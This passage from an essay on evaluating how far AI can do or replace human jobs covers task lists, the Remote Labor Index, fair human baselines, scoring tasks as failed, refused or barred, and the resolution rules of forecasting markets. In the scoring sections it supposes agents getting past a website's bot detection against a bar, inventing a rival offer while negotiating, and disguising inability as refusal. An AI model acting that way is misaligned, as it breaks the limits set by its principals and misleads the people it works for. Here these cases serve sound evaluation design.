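If w rose to 0.85 and nothing else changed, the process would take about 174 minutes and be 2.3 times as fast. Most of that time would be spent on review. Experts might learn to review faster, or skip the review for work that rarely goes wrong. But the formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, which in some jobs could outweigh all the time saved.

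The tasks that AI can't do also limit how much more work a person can do with its help. If an AI did all 60 sealed tasks in the invented job instantly and perfectly, the worker would still have 40 to do. If every task takes the same time, she could do at most 100/40, or 2.5, times as much work as before. If the AI also did the 15 tasks that need outside data, the limit would rise to 100/25, or 4 times.

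The remaining tasks may also change. Epoch AI's staff write questions before podcast interviews. If an AI wrote better questions than they do, someone would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-ups during the recording, and that would become the hard part. A list of tasks drawn up before automation may leave out the ones that matter afterwards. It may also leave out work done between tasks, such as going to meetings or building a client's trust over the years. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* makes this point about GDPval.

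Jobs can be lost before AI can do every task in them. Suppose a company employs 20 people in the invented job, and AI learns to do everything except the five tasks that need a human identity. No single job has been fully automated, but the company has only 100 human tasks left, which is enough for one person. The company can combine tasks this way if any human can do them, such as ringing customers who refuse to talk to a machine, but not if they belong to a particular person, such as signing a personal declaration or appearing on a call with your own boss.

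## A procedure for deciding which tasks count

An employer who automates part of a job needs to know which tasks people will still have to do, and why AI can't do them. The procedure below is one way to find out. It combines the tests and arguments covered so far, and no benchmark or forecasting market discussed here follows all of it.

1. State the claim. Write down whether it is about what AI is able to do, whether AI could replace a worker under present rules, or what harm it could cause. Name the people it has to match, the date, and whether the claim covers every task or a share of tasks, hours or wages.
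2. List all the work that the claim covers, including work that would be hard to test. A log of what several employees did over a few weeks is better than a job description, which probably won't mention the hours they spend on reminders.
3. For each task, ask where the worker has to be, what the task touches outside the computer, and whose identity or authority it needs.
4. Include the task as it is, if possible. If not, replace the awkward part with a substitute, such as a copy of a website, and check the substitute on a sample of real cases. Exclude only what remains, and publish the excluded share in the same unit as the claim.
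5. Give the human baseline and the AI the same tools, accounts and time.
6. Fix the rules and name the adjudicator before anyone knows the results.
7. Record each task as completed, failed, refused or barred.

An evaluator has to list the tasks before deciding what to test, because if she starts with the tasks she knows how to test, she may never notice the others. Mazeika and colleagues got this right by starting the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from every category on Upwork, so anyone can see which categories the index leaves out.

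Substitutes need checking because they can unintentionally make a task easier. Scale Labs reports that the RLI's makers removed personal information from the projects or replaced it with invented details. Brand and Burnham suspect that this sort of cleaning tends to simplify the data (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026). An evaluator could test this by having employees who are cleared to see the originals do some tasks in both versions. If they finish the cleaned version faster or make fewer mistakes, the substitute has removed some of the work.

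### Ten tasks

A worker can do every task in this table at a desk except making coffee. The last two columns show whether each task counts, first for a claim about ability and then for a claim about replacing a worker.

| Task | What it touches | Whose identity or authority it needs | Ability | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur an image | A file | Nobody's | Include | Include |
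| Find mortality data for Cambodia | Public websites | Nobody's | Include, live or on a dated snapshot | Include, live |
| File an expense report | The employer's expense system | The employee's, to declare that the costs are genuine | Use a copy of the system and invented receipts | Include, but the employee makes the declaration |
| Schedule a meeting by email | Three colleagues | The manager's authority | Use simulated colleagues, checked against real ones | Include, with real colleagues |
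| Chase a supplier's invoice | The supplier's staff | The employer's authority | Use a simulated supplier who sometimes ignores messages | Include, with real suppliers |
| Negotiate a purchase | A seller | Authority to spend | Use people paid to play the seller | Include, up to a spending limit |
| Tutor by video | A pupil | Nobody's, if the pupil accepts an AI | Include, with pupils who agree | Include, and count pupils who leave |
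| Sign a contract | The other party | The signatory's | Test the review of the terms and exclude the signature | Include, and record the signature as barred if a person must give it |
| Call the boss on video, pretending to be in the office | The boss | Modrák's own | Test an honest progress report and exclude the pretence | Test an honest progress report |
| Make coffee | A kitchen | Nobody's | Exclude | Exclude from a claim about computer work |

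Several of these tasks combine steps that belong in different columns. An agent can read the receipts for an expense report, convert the currencies and fill in the form. But if the employer wants the employee to confirm that she took a client to dinner, only she can do that. It is better to score her confirmation separately, because recording the whole report as barred would hide how much of it the agent did, and recording it as completed would hide that she still has to confirm the dinner.

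The same goes for the contract. Checking the payment terms against what the parties agreed takes skill, and an AI could do it well or badly. Signing takes a second and almost no skill, but it commits someone to the contract.

Chasing an invoice means getting a supplier to send a bill that the accounts department needs. Like scheduling, it depends on someone else replying, but the supplier has a reason to reply because it wants to be paid, while C may not want the meeting. Suppliers expect such messages from customers, so an agent that identifies itself can chase real invoices without imposing on anyone. The evaluator can record how many invoices arrive, how many days they take and how many are for the wrong amount.

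Negotiation is harder to simulate because a language model playing the seller has no money at stake and may accept low offers too easily. One solution is to hire people as sellers and pay them a share of any amount they get above a minimum price. If the AI and human buyers face the same sellers in random order, their average prices can be compared fairly.

Tutoring, which the RLI leaves out, is hard to judge right after a lesson, since a pupil can enjoy the lesson and remember none of it a month later. An evaluator with a month could randomly assign willing pupils to an AI or a human tutor, tell them which they had, and give both groups the same exam at the end.

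Pretending to be in the office on Modrák's call doesn't count as a task in either column, but for different reasons. If the claim is about ability, the pretence is excluded because his identity isn't a skill. It never gets onto the list for a claim about replacement, because his employer isn't paying anyone to do it and would have no use for an AI that did. The pretence belongs on the list only if the claim covers everything a worker can do at a computer, as Ngo's does.

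### Failed, refused and barred

Suppose a job consists of 100 equally important tasks. An AI completes 70, fails 12, refuses 8 and is barred from 10. These results give at least three different success rates, depending on which tasks are counted.

- For a claim about replacement, the AI completes 70% of the job. The employer needs someone else for the remaining 30 tasks, whatever the reason.
- On the 82 tasks that it was willing and allowed to do, it succeeds about 85% of the time.
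- For a claim about ability, its success rate on the whole job is somewhere from 70% to 88%, because nobody knows how it would have done on the 18 tasks it refused or was barred from.

The evaluator can narrow that last range by testing the AI on the barred tasks somewhere it is allowed to do them, such as on a copy of a website that blocks bots. If the AI completes six of the 10, its ability is between 76% and 84%. The replacement figure stays at 70%, because completing a task on a copy doesn't get the work done.

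The right label isn't always obvious, because an agent that says "I can't help with that" may be refusing a task it could do or hiding that it can't do it. The evaluator can check by repeating the task without the part the agent might object to. If an agent declines to call the boss while posing as Modrák but gives a good progress report under its own name, it refused because of the pretence. If it gets the report wrong, it would probably have failed the call anyway.

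Some refusals are correct. An agent that won't claim expenses for a dinner that never took place has behaved as an honest employee should, so the task shouldn't count against it. To avoid excusing every refusal, the evaluator can give the same request to the human workers. If most of them also refuse, the evaluator should drop the task from both scores.

An agent may also ignore a bar and finish the task. For example, it might get past a website's bot detection and download the table the employer wants, even though it wasn't allowed to. The evaluator should record the task as barred and report the breach separately. Otherwise, an agent could raise its score by breaking rules.

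Sometimes a rule interrupts the test itself. According to a Chinese report on ifeng, US export controls cut short Claude Fable 5's first run on the RLI, so it missed 22 projects. Scoring those projects as failures would have lowered the result for a reason unrelated to Claude's ability to make 3D models or sound effects.

### The same conditions for people and AI

When the RLI launched, agents had far less time than the freelancers. Brand and Burnham note that agents had one hour per project, on machines with little of the relevant software. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. This setup still doesn't quite match a freelancer's, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux. Brand and Burnham point out that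 agents have to use less capable alternatives.

The instructions at launch also told the agents not to ask questions. A freelancer can usually ask the client what "modern" means before spending 20 hours on a logo. The RLI's briefs were meant to be complete, but a client's answer might still have prevented some failures.

Other differences favour the AI. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, assume a date that has now passed. One is to analyse the energy market for the first half of 2025. A model that searches the web today can read what happened, which an expert working at the time could not. A fair rerun would have to restrict the search to pages from before the task's date, or give a new group of experts the same hindsight.

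The RLI's human baseline also includes no failures. The freelancers supplied work they had already finished, so the comparison leaves out projects that missed the deadline or that the client rejected. Evaluators accept flaws in the AI's work if they are similar to small flaws in the freelancer's, but this doesn't show how often a newly hired freelancer would succeed. To show that AI matches freelancers, someone would have to give the same briefs to new freelancers and have evaluators judge their work in the same way.

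If both sides get the same tools, we have to decide whether the people may use AI. Hernández-Orallo argues in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that tests should let people use the tools they normally work with, the way many maths exams allow calculators. I think he is right if the claim is that AI can replace workers. The employer is choosing between an AI working alone and a person who already uses AI, so the test should compare those two. If the claim is about ability, it makes more sense for the people to work without AI, because otherwise their scores would partly reflect what the AI can do.

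Hernández-Orallo also wants evaluators to count all the resources that go into a result, including human labour that is easy to overlook. His example is restaurant customers who order on their own phones and so do some of the waiter's work without pay. If an employee spends 15 minutes sorting receipts so that an agent can file an expense report in two, the report took 17 minutes.

The agent should also have the same accounts as the human worker. Without a login for the expense system, neither an agent nor a new employee could file an expense report. The evaluator should set up any account the employer could easily create before the test begins, but if the employer refuses to give an AI access, the task is barred.

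Epoch AI has built a test like this from its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and mark the results by the standards they apply to their colleagues. The models have to find the context and use the tools themselves. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

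That 65% is the share of requirements met, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the work was good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including two newer ones, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. An evaluator can publish both figures, but only the result against the employee standard is direct evidence of whether a company could do without the employee.

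### Rules that forecasters already use

Forecasters have had to settle many of these questions because a bet needs an outcome. In Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, people bet on the highest score that the RLI's makers will report by the end of 2026. Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* is based on the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could hire in place of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition of AGI that its expert panel used.

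| | RLI market | AGI market | Forecasting Research Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work covered | The RLI's freelance projects | Remote work | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human comparison | The freelancer's finished work | Nearly everyone except rare superstars and barely literate workers | Professionals at the 90th percentile, as of 2025 |
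| Cost | No more than a person's wages for the same work | Low enough that hiring the AI commonly makes sense | Up to five times the cost of human labour |
| Legal and ethical bars | No specific rule | Ignored | No specific rule |
| Who decides | Eli Lifland | The creator, or an outsider if needed | A majority of the panel |

The RLI market has the most detailed rules on fairness. An AI counts only if it works within "realistic deployment constraints" and has no systematic advantage over the human workers, such as internet access they lacked. If there is evidence that a model was trained on the test, its score can be adjusted or thrown out.

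The cost rule lets an AI spend more if it completes more projects. Suppose five projects cost $50, $100, $200, $400 and $1,000 when people do them, and the AI completes any two. The rule adds the prices of the two cheapest projects, which gives $150, then allows $100, the higher of those two prices, for each of the three projects the AI didn't complete. The AI may therefore spend $450 in total, or $90 per project. If it completed any three, it could spend $350 plus $200 for each of the other two, which is $750 in total, or $150 per project.

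This could affect how the market resolves. The median RLI project cost $200, so an AI that completes fewer than half of them can't be allowed more than $200 per project on average, and the limit may be much lower. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% on the leaderboard of 10 November 2026. At one point, bettors gave only an 11% chance that the final score would be at least 40% but below 50%. Lifland would have to check what the attempts cost before accepting the 41.3% score.

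People began betting on the AGI market before its rules were finished, even though its creator, who posts as dreev, had asked them not to. An early version on Manifold required an AI to pass a long, adversarial Turing test to count as AGI. A commenter objected that an AI with good values wouldn't deceive people into thinking it was human. Dreev first suggested having the human players pretend to be machines, so that the AI wouldn't have to lie about being one, and later dropped the requirement. He now wants to avoid failing an AI for "dumb reasons like being unwilling to lie".

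Dreev was sensible to remove the Turing test, since an AI that won't lie is refusing the test rather than failing it. The definition that the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used for its own AGI forecasts makes passing such a test the condition, so an AI that always admitted to being an AI might never meet it. But anyone who had bet on a late date because of the Turing test lost part of their reason for the bet when the rules changed. Dreev also bets in his own market. He has promised to explain his reasoning and to hand over the final decision if necessary, but one bettor sold his position because he didn't think people should bet on markets that involve judgement calls.

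The commenter who had objected to the Turing test also proposed running a trial market to find gaps in the rules, then cancelling it and opening the real one. Evaluators could do the same with about 10 tasks that they discard afterwards. The trial would show, for example, that nobody had decided how to score an agent that asks a question and gets no reply. If a gap still turns up during the real test, the adjudicator can publish the scores under both the old and new rules. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* similarly recommends that forecasters register their predictions in advance and compare them with what happens.

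The Forecasting Research Institute's definition avoids some disputes by allowing exceptions. If an occupation has 20 tasks, AI can fall short on two, such as signing the contract and calling the boss, and still qualify in that occupation. However, the definition applies to every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short on three of 20 tasks in just one of them would keep AI from counting as AGI. The definition also leaves out mainly physical occupations, including any computer work they involve.

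Fixing the human comparison at 2025 keeps the target from moving as people get better AI tools, but it makes the definition less useful to an employer in 2035, who won't be choosing between an AI and a worker from 2025. The cost limit also makes the definition less useful to employers. An AI that costs four times as much as a person would qualify, but few employers would hire it unless it were much better or faster. The definition is therefore more about whether AI can do a task than whether it will replace the people who do it.

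Even a careful definition can be stated inconsistently. A footnote in the institute's own post describes the condition as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is considerably stricter than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

### What AI can do and what it is allowed to do

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes what AI will be able to do from what it will be allowed to do. He suggests that automating most of a physician's tasks may one day be possible but might never happen because of ethical objections or social pressure. This distinction explains why no single list of tasks suits every claim.

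A claim about raw ability should ignore whether AI is allowed to do the task. For example, the definition of AGI in Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* measures cognitive abilities that well-educated people often have and isn't meant to predict automation. Permission has to count in a claim about replacing workers, because an employer can't use an AI physician that the law forbids, however good it is.

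The AGI market falls in between. Dreev ignores legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for preferring a human, but he still requires that someone has turned the AI into a usable product at a reasonable price. A market like this could resolve YES while hospitals, courts and banks were still required to hire people, which matters to anyone using its price to plan a career.

For a claim about risk, the barred tasks are often the most important ones to test. A fraudster will ignore a website's terms of use, and an agent may do so without being told to. In the purchase negotiation, for example, an evaluator testing ability records the price. If she were testing risk, she would also record whether the agent invented a rival offer to get it, and an agent that honestly got a worse price would score higher than one that lied. A refusal is reassuring only if the agent still refuses when the request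 is reworded. Failing at the task is less reassuring, because the next model may succeed.

Leaving barred tasks out of an ability score can make the AI look more capable than it is, because people sometimes make rules in response to bad performance. If a hospital bans an AI from prescribing because it kept getting doses wrong, leaving out prescribing removes real failures from the score. A rule that jurors must be human is different, since it would apply even to an AI with perfect judgement. The evaluator should therefore ask whether the people who made the rule would drop it if the AI proved reliable. If they would, the task should stay in the ability score until someone has tested the AI on it safely, for instance by having the AI prescribe for past patients and doctors check the doses. If no test is possible, the evaluator should report a range, like the 70% to 88% above.

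The opposite objection is that counting barred tasks measures law and custom instead of AI. For a claim about replacement, this is true and unavoidable, because law and custom help determine whether a company still needs a person. Custom also affects demand. Hernández-Orallo mentions that people value handmade food even when a machine could make it, and some parents will likewise prefer a human tutor. Nothing bars the AI tutor in that case, so the pupils it loses should lower its result.

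The evaluator can at least show how the law affects the result by giving the date and place of the test and listing the rule that bars each task. Suppose a new law lifted the bars on the six tasks that the AI had completed on copies, and the AI did equally well on the real ones. Its replacement figure would rise from 70% to 76% on the day the law took effect, and readers could tell from the list that the AI itself hadn't improved.
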